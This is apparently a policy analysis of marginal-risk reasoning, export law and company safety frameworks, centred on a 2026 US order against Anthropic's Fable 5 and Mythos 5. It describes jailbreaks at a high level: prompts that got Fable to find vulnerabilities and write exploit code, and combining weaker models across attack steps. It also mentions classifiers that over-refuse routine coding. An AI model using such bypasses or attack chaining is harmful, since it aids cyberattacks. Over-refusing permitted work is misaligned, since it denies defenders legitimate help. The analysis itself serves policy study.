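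FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, starts from the opposite assumption in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whose subtitle calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". The leaderboard ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The subtitle would be exactly right if every attacker knew the ranking and switched to the model that cost least to jailbreak. If some attackers don't switch, stronger safeguards on one model still do some good, for the same reason that restricting it does.

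### Several weaker models in place of a stronger one

The third condition fails when models have different strengths. Take an attack with three steps, each of which has to succeed. A strong restricted model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Two weaker models are uneven:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Weaker model X | 90% | 20% | 90% | 16% |
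| Weaker model Y | 40% | 80% | 40% | 13% |
| X for steps 1 and 3, Y for step 2 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

Neither weaker model is a good substitute alone, but together they outperform the model the government restricted. The attacker has to know which one to use at each step, which takes skill or a lot of trial and error. The figures are invented, and real models of the same generation often fail at the same hard step. When they do, combining them helps much less.

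Software that divides the work among models would remove the need for that skill. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, says that its system Fugu, which coordinates several AI agents, "matches the performance of Fable and Mythos". R Street Institute repeated the claim in June as evidence that restrictions don't work, and described Fugu as designed to operate around export controls. But this is Sakana's claim about its own product, and matching those models on general tests would be little evidence that Fugu can build exploits. A system of this kind also depends on the models it calls, and the developers of any closed ones can cut it off. AISLE's scanner is better evidence that the surrounding system can make up for a weaker model, though only for finding flaws.

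In the formula, uB is therefore the uplift from the best combination an attacker can assemble. An evaluator who compares A with each rival separately will tend to underestimate uB.

### Defenders need a substitute too

The same formula gives the loss to defenders. If M defenders would have used A and a share t of them switch to B, they lose M × (vA − t × vB), where vA and vB are the help each model gives a defender. The loss is zero if the two models are equally helpful to defenders and every defender switches.

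R Street Institute argues that tiered access shuts out defenders while attackers keep comparable open models. This is true only if defenders are less able than attackers to switch to those models, or benefit less from them. Otherwise, a hospital that can't get Mythos could download the same open model as the attacker. R Street's own figures also cast doubt on the claim of parity. On CyberGym, a Berkeley test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so the older model failed about twice as often. If that gap carries over to real work, withholding Mythos Preview deprives both defenders and attackers of some capability.

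Defenders are probably less likely than attackers to switch to a substitute when model A is restricted. A bank has to approve its suppliers and protect its customers' data, and its own rules or a government's may forbid a Chinese model. A criminal has none of these obligations. If 90% of attackers switch to an equal substitute but only 40% of defenders do, attackers keep 90% of the help they got from A and defenders keep 40%. The restriction then favours attackers, even though the models are equal and the rule is the same for everyone. Some defenders do switch under pressure, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in.

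R Street also argues that a bank with the same model as its attacker has the advantage, because it can scan its own source code. This is plausible for software the bank writes itself. The argument supports broad access to A, but the bank keeps the same advantage when both sides use B instead.

Vetted access is meant to avoid the loss by letting selected defenders keep using A, but defenders the developer didn't select still bear it. By June, Project Glasswing had grown from 50 organisations to 200, and R Street complains that large, well-known companies got in first. Some of the benefit reaches everyone, because when Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the update protects every user who installs it.

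### What a few months' lead buys

So far the formula treats B as either available or not, but usually B will become available later. If the best open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated in July, restricting a leading model gains about that much time before anyone can download an equally capable one.

Its worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they use the restricted model to find a set of flaws and publish the repairs, and half of the systems still vulnerable install them every three months. After t months the share still exposed is

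(1/2)^(t/3)

which is about 40% after four months and 20% after seven. An attacker who gets an equal model at that point finds that the flaws still work on 40% or 20% of the systems. The rate is only an illustration, and a steady rate flatters the result, because some owners update within days and others hardly ever do. The second column of figures below assumes that half of the systems have a one-month half-life and the other half a 12-month one. The last assumes that protection takes three years to reach half of those at risk, as it might with a vaccine.

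| Lead | Half every 3 months | Half quick, half slow | Half every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 57% | 96% |
| 4 months | 40% | 43% | 93% |
| 7 months | 20% | 34% | 87% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 79% |

When some systems are updated later than others, most of the benefit of a lead comes in the first few months, because a longer lead barely helps the neglected systems that remain. In biology, a seven-month lead provides very little benefit by itself, so a restriction has to last much longer to be worthwhile.

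Patches can also shorten the lead. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying a security patch. They may not need a model as good as the one that found the flaw, because the patch shows them roughly where to look. Systems that haven't installed the patch could therefore be in more danger just after its release than just before. The lead is least useful when people with early access only collect a long list of flaws, and most useful when they can also write patches and get them installed.

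### Risk added to what?

Evaluators use different baselines for what would be available without model A, although the argument so far assumes they agree. Suppose attackers succeed 30% of the time with the new model, 28% with a rival's model, 25% with the same developer's previous model, 18% with the best model of a year ago and 10% unaided.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Marginal risk |
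|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 20 points |
| Best model of a year ago | 18% | 12 points |
| Developer's previous model | 25% | 5 points |
| Rival's current model | 28% | 2 points |

The debate over open weights made the idea of marginal risk prominent. A 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model by the risk it adds to that from closed models and from sources other than AI, such as the internet. Before that, people who warned about open models had often described what the models could do without asking whether a search engine could do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agreed that marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one. It added that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from a common cause is far worse than a 5% rise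 from a rare one. It also noted that nobody had settled whether the baseline includes current AI systems, and whose, a question that has dominated the discussion since.

Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers still used various baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk and give false reassurance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed the companies' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify whether the baseline is the world before modern AI or a world that already includes the riskiest available models. In the table, the result is 20 points or two, depending on that choice.

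According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare a release with existing tools and closed models. The framework adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because people can fine-tune the model afterwards and weaken its protections further. It proposes repeating the evaluation when a model's capabilities change enough, and it reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models.

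### Foreign availability in US export law

The substitution argument is much older than AI. US export rules call it foreign availability: a control on an American product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has a procedure for deciding when this is so. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, in the version current on 26 June 2026, requires four things:

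1. Available in fact: the country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
2. A non-US source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
3. Sufficient quantity: there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective. For a country on the controlled list, such as China, that means enough for its military needs.
4. Comparable quality: the item is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

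If BIS refuses a company's licence application on national security grounds, the company has 90 days to claim foreign availability. Anyone may also ask BIS at any time to drop the control altogether. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, BIS drops the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding.

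Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would fail under the export rule because OpenAI is an American company, even though a substitute's origin doesn't matter for marginal risk. A Chinese open-weight model easily meets the first two conditions, since its public download page shows both that it is available and who supplies it. Quantity is harder to judge. Copies of the weights cost almost nothing, but running the larger models takes many chips, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones. A claimant would have to show that China can run the model on the scale its military needs.

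Comparable quality is the condition most likely to fail. If a model is restricted on cyber grounds, the purpose of the control suggests comparing models on cyber ability. No open-weight model has yet matched the best closed ones across the range of cyber skills, and one that does will probably arrive months later. If that lag is four to seven months and the assessment takes the full four months allowed, a developer could expect a favourable decision eight to 11 months after release. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in under three months, so the test would tend to lift restrictions on models that were no longer the most capable.

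A presidential override lasts six months and can be extended by up to 12 more. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying country to end the availability, and if the talks fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement. Talks over published weights can only fail, because no government can recall the copies. Taken literally, the rule therefore lets the government delay lifting the requirement by at most 18 months in such cases.

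It is doubtful that a company could rely on these rules. They cover only national security controls on "items", a term that fits a file of model weights better than a service that answers questions from abroad. They are also outdated. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the controlled countries on 11 June 2026, the day before the order against Fable 5. Their stated authority is the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, so a claimant might first have to argue that the procedure still binds the department.

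### Company rules that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have included the substitution argument in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with such a framework by October 2025 referred to rivals' models in some way.

| Company | Version | How other models can affect its decisions |
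|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
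| Meta | February 2025 | Its critical threshold covers only harm that would not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond publicly available research and tools |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support the claim.

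The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work fairly well between two closed models, since neither company could let its safeguards become weaker than the other's. It requires almost nothing when the comparable model is open-weight, because any filter is more protective than published weights that people can modify. Once an open model reaches the relevant level of danger, nearly all the constraint has to come from the condition about overall risk.

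That condition is hard to verify. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025 while unsure whether it had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder, since the rival may keep them secret and commercial pressure gives a company a motive to find them weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. All the companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can check.

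Alongside its 2025 clause, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, makes the company's restraint depend on its position relative to competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse a change in Version 3.0.

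There is a real argument for the change, because a pause removes little risk for long if a rival is a few weeks behind, as the formula would predict when uB is close to uA. But a condition that requires a significant lead will seldom be met in a close race. In November, the top three models on Artificial Analysis's index were within two points of each other, so each company could have concluded that its own pause would achieve nothing.

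### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Marginal risk has also entered the way companies grade failures of their safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity, with comments open until 21 December and a warning not to rely on it yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

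- Capability gain: zero if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing models and tools, three if it gives roughly what the model could do without safeguards.
- Capability scope: zero if it works for a single action or target, three if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
- Ease of deployment: zero if an expert has to steer the model throughout, three if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.
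- Ease of discovery: zero if finding it takes great expense or privileged access, three if anyone can look it up.

The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic would score low if attackers can already buy that service on the black market, even if the jailbreak is easy to find and use.

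An earlier draft by Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, works in much the same way. Scoring stops when capability gain is zero. The appendix gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates as only informational. Staff may raise the calculated rating, for example when no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

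Anthropic applies the same idea to what Fable 5 will do for ordinary customers. Anthropic's classifiers are designed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and to be less strict about vulnerabilities those models can find easily. As other models improve, Fable 5 may be allowed to do more.

In the formula's terms, capability gain is uA − uB, which is the benefit of blocking a jailbreak if every attacker would otherwise switch to the best alternative. That is a fair approximation for skilled attackers, but it understates the harm from others, because a jailbreak in a famous product reaches people who would never have found the alternative. The ease-of-discovery score captures part of this, but because capability gain caps the rating, a high discovery score can't raise it when capability gain is zero. The ratings also depend on a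 current and accurate list of what other models can do, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in each entry.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The main objection to all these rules is that they permit any level of risk if it arrives in small enough steps. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time unaided, and each new model raises that rate two percentage points above what it is with the best existing model. Reviewers who compare each model with its predecessor see only a two-point increase and approve it, but after ten releases attackers succeed 30% of the time. A rule that lets each model increase the existing risk by a tenth is worse because the increases compound, so ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6 and twenty by 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls the practice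 a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight releases, though it also sees value in comparing new models with others on the market.

Models that rivals are expected to release can have the same effect as those already released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies count the models they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Williams and colleagues add that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also cite asbestos cases in which a worker breathed dust at several mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner could truthfully say it had made no difference, but some courts have held all of them liable.

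The blog post *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to laboratories doing risky virus research, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. This example doesn't support the criticism, because marginal risk counts against an eleventh laboratory almost as strongly as against the first. Ten such laboratories create about a 9.6% chance of a pandemic in a given month, and an eleventh adds 0.9 points. In the comments, the author gives an example that suits the argument better, with three developers each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely, and removing one lowers that only to 96%. Each developer seems to matter little because the other two already make a disaster very likely.

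The availability of a comparable model excuses weaker safeguards mainly where one model can substitute for another, as with an attacker who needs only one source of help, or where the danger is already overwhelming. Accident risks mostly add up across models. A model that gives bad medical advice harms more people as more people use it, whatever other chatbots do. If two models each have an independent 1% risk of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A company therefore can't use a rival's weak safeguards to justify lowering its own against these risks, even if its reasoning about attackers is correct.

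One reply accepts the objection but keeps marginal risk for a narrower purpose. Officials can use marginal risk against current alternatives to judge what restricting one model would achieve today, but they need a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Estimating risk against a fixed baseline is feasible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models particular crimes, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, by estimating the risk when nobody gains significantly from AI and then adding AI's contribution. In the ten-release example, a reviewer using that baseline would see a total of 20 points at the end and could set a limit in advance.

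The export rules contain a simpler precaution, meant to stop a series of harmless-looking exceptions from adding up to repeal of a control. When BIS approves a licence because of foreign availability, it approves only the quantity in the application, and it must refuse if the approval would itself defeat the control.

Another reply to the substitution argument is to restrict several models at once. Suppose A and B each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the next best model raises it by two, and attackers who lose access to one model switch to the best one left. If 1,000 attackers each make one attempt, restricting only A or only B prevents no successful attacks, while restricting both prevents 180. In that situation, the substitution argument is a reason to treat the two models alike by restricting both. Google DeepMind's framework similarly states that its recommended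 security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. A joint restriction requires someone with authority over both developers, and it comes too late if B's weights are already public.

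## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US order of 12 June 2026 covered only Anthropic's models, although the government also has authority over OpenAI and could have restricted comparable models from both companies. Officials withdrew the order 18 days later, after a dispute largely about whether other models could do the same things.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

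At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand that, until further notice, Anthropic get an individual licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. This covered most foreign citizens in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, and by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

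Lutnick gave little explanation for the order. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its report, carried as Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes a fear in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter gave no details, and that officials had described a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 only verbally. The diversion and jailbreak concerns are connected if foreign agents could have used the jailbreak, but they call for different evidence.

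### Accounts from unnamed sources

The public first learned of Amazon's role from unnamed sources, and Anthropic later confirmed part of their account. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts of how the finding reached the White House still come from anonymous sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that Andy Jassy, its chief executive, mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They said he also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories. If they are right, the order singled out one company's models even though Jassy's warning covered all frontier models. Jeffrey Kessler,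 who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee asked him in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Accounts of the negotiations on 12 June also come mainly from interested parties. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei told officials the bypass was narrow. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. All three accounts could be true, since officials might approve a model and then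 become alarmed by a new finding.

The most alarming claim, that a China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos, is also the weakest. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected this. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the matter with it and that it prohibits use of its products from within China. A determined intruder could ignore that prohibition, so the reply doesn't refute the claim. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, with no published evidence.

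Several reports attributed the escalation to bad relations between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. According to sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), personality differences and haste had led officials to use a blunt measure. These accounts of officials' motives are hard to check, and they don't settle whether the order was justified.

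### Trusted partners, GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the June order.

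Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. Officials seem to have trusted a list of named users before they trusted Fable's classifiers, although Anthropic had built Fable to be safe for unvetted users.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few customers at the government's request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the announcement, without naming the company, as describing "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable release process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more critical. He said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on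 Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. His complaint suggests that officials had more say than the announcement implied, since a company that only shares its list still chooses its own customers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise describes the release as limited to "approved customers".

On 30 June Lutnick ended the controls on both Anthropic models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

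The licence requirement ended for both models. Lutnick's statement names both, and according to Reuters' reading of the letter, carried in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), neither needed a licence any longer. Some later accounts imply that part of the restriction survived. S&P Global, for example, wrote in July that the agency had partially reversed it. The confusion probably arose because access to Mythos 5, which had never been a public product, remained limited. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to the US organisations approved on 26 June, and was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

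As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for a hearing or appeal.

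### What one matching task can show

Anthropic's statement of 12 June relied on equivalence in three ways:

1. The capability in the report was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5.
2. The safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".
3. If the government applied the same standard to everyone, new releases would essentially stop.

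The first claim concerns one task, and the company later published evidence for it. On 30 June it reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. All the models it tested, at least eight including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

The matching results support the conclusion that the behaviour Amazon demonstrated gave an attacker almost nothing new. They don't show that Haiku 4.5 is as capable as Fable 5, because a task that every model passes, like a saturated benchmark, can't distinguish between them. Harder tests do distinguish between models, as ExploitBench did between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

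They also don't show what else the same technique might have unlocked. If it unlocked a capability no other model offers in one use out of five, and the researchers tried it on five randomly chosen flaws, the chance of missing that capability every time would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Amazon's researchers presumably didn't choose at random, and Anthropic has not published the number of attempts or how precisely its prompts pointed the weaker models towards the flaws. AISLE's experiment on the FreeBSD flaw showed how much such pointers can help.

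Anthropic's account also became less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic's tests suggest the code added little danger, but officials who had seen the full report on 12 June had reason to find the first description incomplete.

The second claim is about risk and depends on the safeguards holding. According to Anthropic, only the safeguards keep Mythos 5's offensive ability out of Fable 5, and the government doubted they were strong enough. The comparison with GPT-5.5 therefore establishes the second claim only if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said.

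The third claim is right about the standard as Anthropic described it, since testers have found narrow jailbreaks in every leading system. But a government could adopt a rule that covers only a few models, by acting on a narrow jailbreak only when the model behind the safeguards is the most dangerous available.

### The open letter's two claims

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had just over 40 signatories that evening, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. By Tuesday there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

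The signatories made two main arguments. First, Fable 5 was not unique in its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes them calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this. They believed that people could use GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet or Kimi 2.7 to reproduce the method in Amazon's report. Second, the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports.

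These claims conflict if both are taken at full strength. If other models are just as good, defenders lose little by switching to them. But if the withdrawn models were the best, the order also denied them to attackers who might have got hold of them. The letter is consistent only if the first claim is about the demonstrated behaviour and the second is about the models as a whole. Defenders might also lose more than attackers because they are slower to switch, as the substitution formula allows, but that loss would come from the barriers to switching, not from the order's choice of model.

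Each claim fits one of the two models much better than the other. When its classifiers flagged a cyber request, Fable 5 already sent it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept running throughout. Defenders whose requests were flagged were therefore getting answers from Opus 4.8 before the order and could still get them afterwards. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories themselves said Fable's protections were "so aggressive" that security specialists joked about them on launch day. Defenders mostly lost Fable's help with ordinary programming and whatever code review the classifiers let through.

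Mythos 5 was a real loss because it lacked those blocks. Stamos told Axios that the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to produce proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. Only a small group of vetted partners had Mythos 5, and none of the arguments about GPT-5.5 or Kimi show that those models could replace it. The signatories' first argument is a good defence of Fable 5, and their second is a good reason to restore Mythos 5 to its partners.

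### Moussouris's assessment

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also signed the open letter. She called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said defenders prompt models the same way the researchers did. Finding a fault, fixing it and writing a test to confirm the repair is ordinary defensive work, and in her view a model that does it has not escaped its guardrails. She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026).

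This seems to conflict with an earlier report. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* says she described a series of prompts that bypassed Fable's guardrails, but this is the newspaper's paraphrase, and she may not have put it that way. Anthropic's account falls between the two, saying that the technique got past a safeguard but only into the safety margin.

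Her prediction was only partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so the behaviour could be stopped. But the classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which is roughly the harm to defenders she expected. Fable 5 now refuses, at least when prompted with this technique, to do something that eight or more other models will do.

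### The case for the government

The best argument for the order holds even if Fable 5 had not shown any unique capability. Anthropic had said publicly that the model behind Fable was extraordinarily good at attacks and that its safeguards made it fit for public release. Fortune reported that two days after the launch, the head of a credible partner told officials about a way past those safeguards. Nobody yet knew how far the bypass went. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the official case as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

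Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of suspension does one unit of harm, and that leaving the model on does 50 units a day if the jailbreak is broad enough to reach abilities no other model offers. Suspension is then the better choice whenever the chance of a broad jailbreak exceeds 2%, so officials who put it at 10% on the first evening would have been right to act. Suppose they then learned that other models matched all five demonstrated tasks, which would happen 33% of the time with a broad jailbreak of the kind described above and always with a narrow one. The chance of a broad one would fall to about 3.5%, still above the threshold. Anthropic's comparison was useful evidence, but a cautious official could accept all of it and still want the technique tested on harder tasks.

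Such tests take less than 18 days, however, and a suspension needs fresh justification as results come in. Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials from the first weekend. The calculation also assumes that switching the model off was the only option, but officials could have asked for a narrower filter immediately. Sacks says officials did ask for a fix and Anthropic refused, which, if true, is the government's best reply.

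The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5. Its partners already had a version without Fable's cyber blocks, so officials learned nothing new about what the partners could do when someone found a way past those blocks. To justify cutting the partners off, the government needed evidence that someone had diverted the model or was likely to, and the only public claim of that kind is the single-source report about a China-linked group. Treating the two versions alike made sense if the concern was the underlying model, but the reported discovery concerned only Fable's safeguards.

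Kessler told Congress that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, had assessed the risk. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide ban, though the alarm may still have had some basis, since strong safeguards can have a vulnerability.

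### Similar models, different treatment

Hoefer distinguishes two grounds on which a government might control a model. The first is that the model adds to what an adversary could already do. The second is that the model has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. The second is easier to administer because the first requires current knowledge of every rival model.

The government's decisions in June don't follow either rule consistently. Under a marginal-risk rule, a task that Haiku 4.5 can do would not have triggered an order. If capability alone were enough, OpenAI's models should have faced the same treatment. On 22 June OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no comparable pushback. OpenAI was expanding its partnerships with organisations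 in countries including Australia, France and Japan, while Anthropic could not let any foreign national use Mythos 5.

"Mythos-like" was Axios' own phrase, and the scores support it only for reproducing known vulnerabilities, not for building new exploits or carrying out a long attack. Still, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 were both for selected security users, so their access was more alike than that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials could have defended treating them differently by citing a gap on harder tests, but the White House did not respond when Axios asked.

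Four days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small approved group. That looks more like a rule based on capability, and it made the treatment of the two companies more similar. But OpenAI agreed to a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its own, which is much harder for a company to plan for.

### Export law and an online service

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Kessler said the letter needed no review by other departments either. Commerce based the letter on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence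 users in certain countries.

Critics object first that using a model online isn't an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the same bureau treated remote use of cloud software as not subject to its controls. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the bureau already had that power.

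The government would probably answer that access makes distillation possible and so amounts to a slow release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a precedent that counts against this argument. Under the rules, it is not a deemed export to give a foreign person in the United States a program's compiled form, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing compiled software a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

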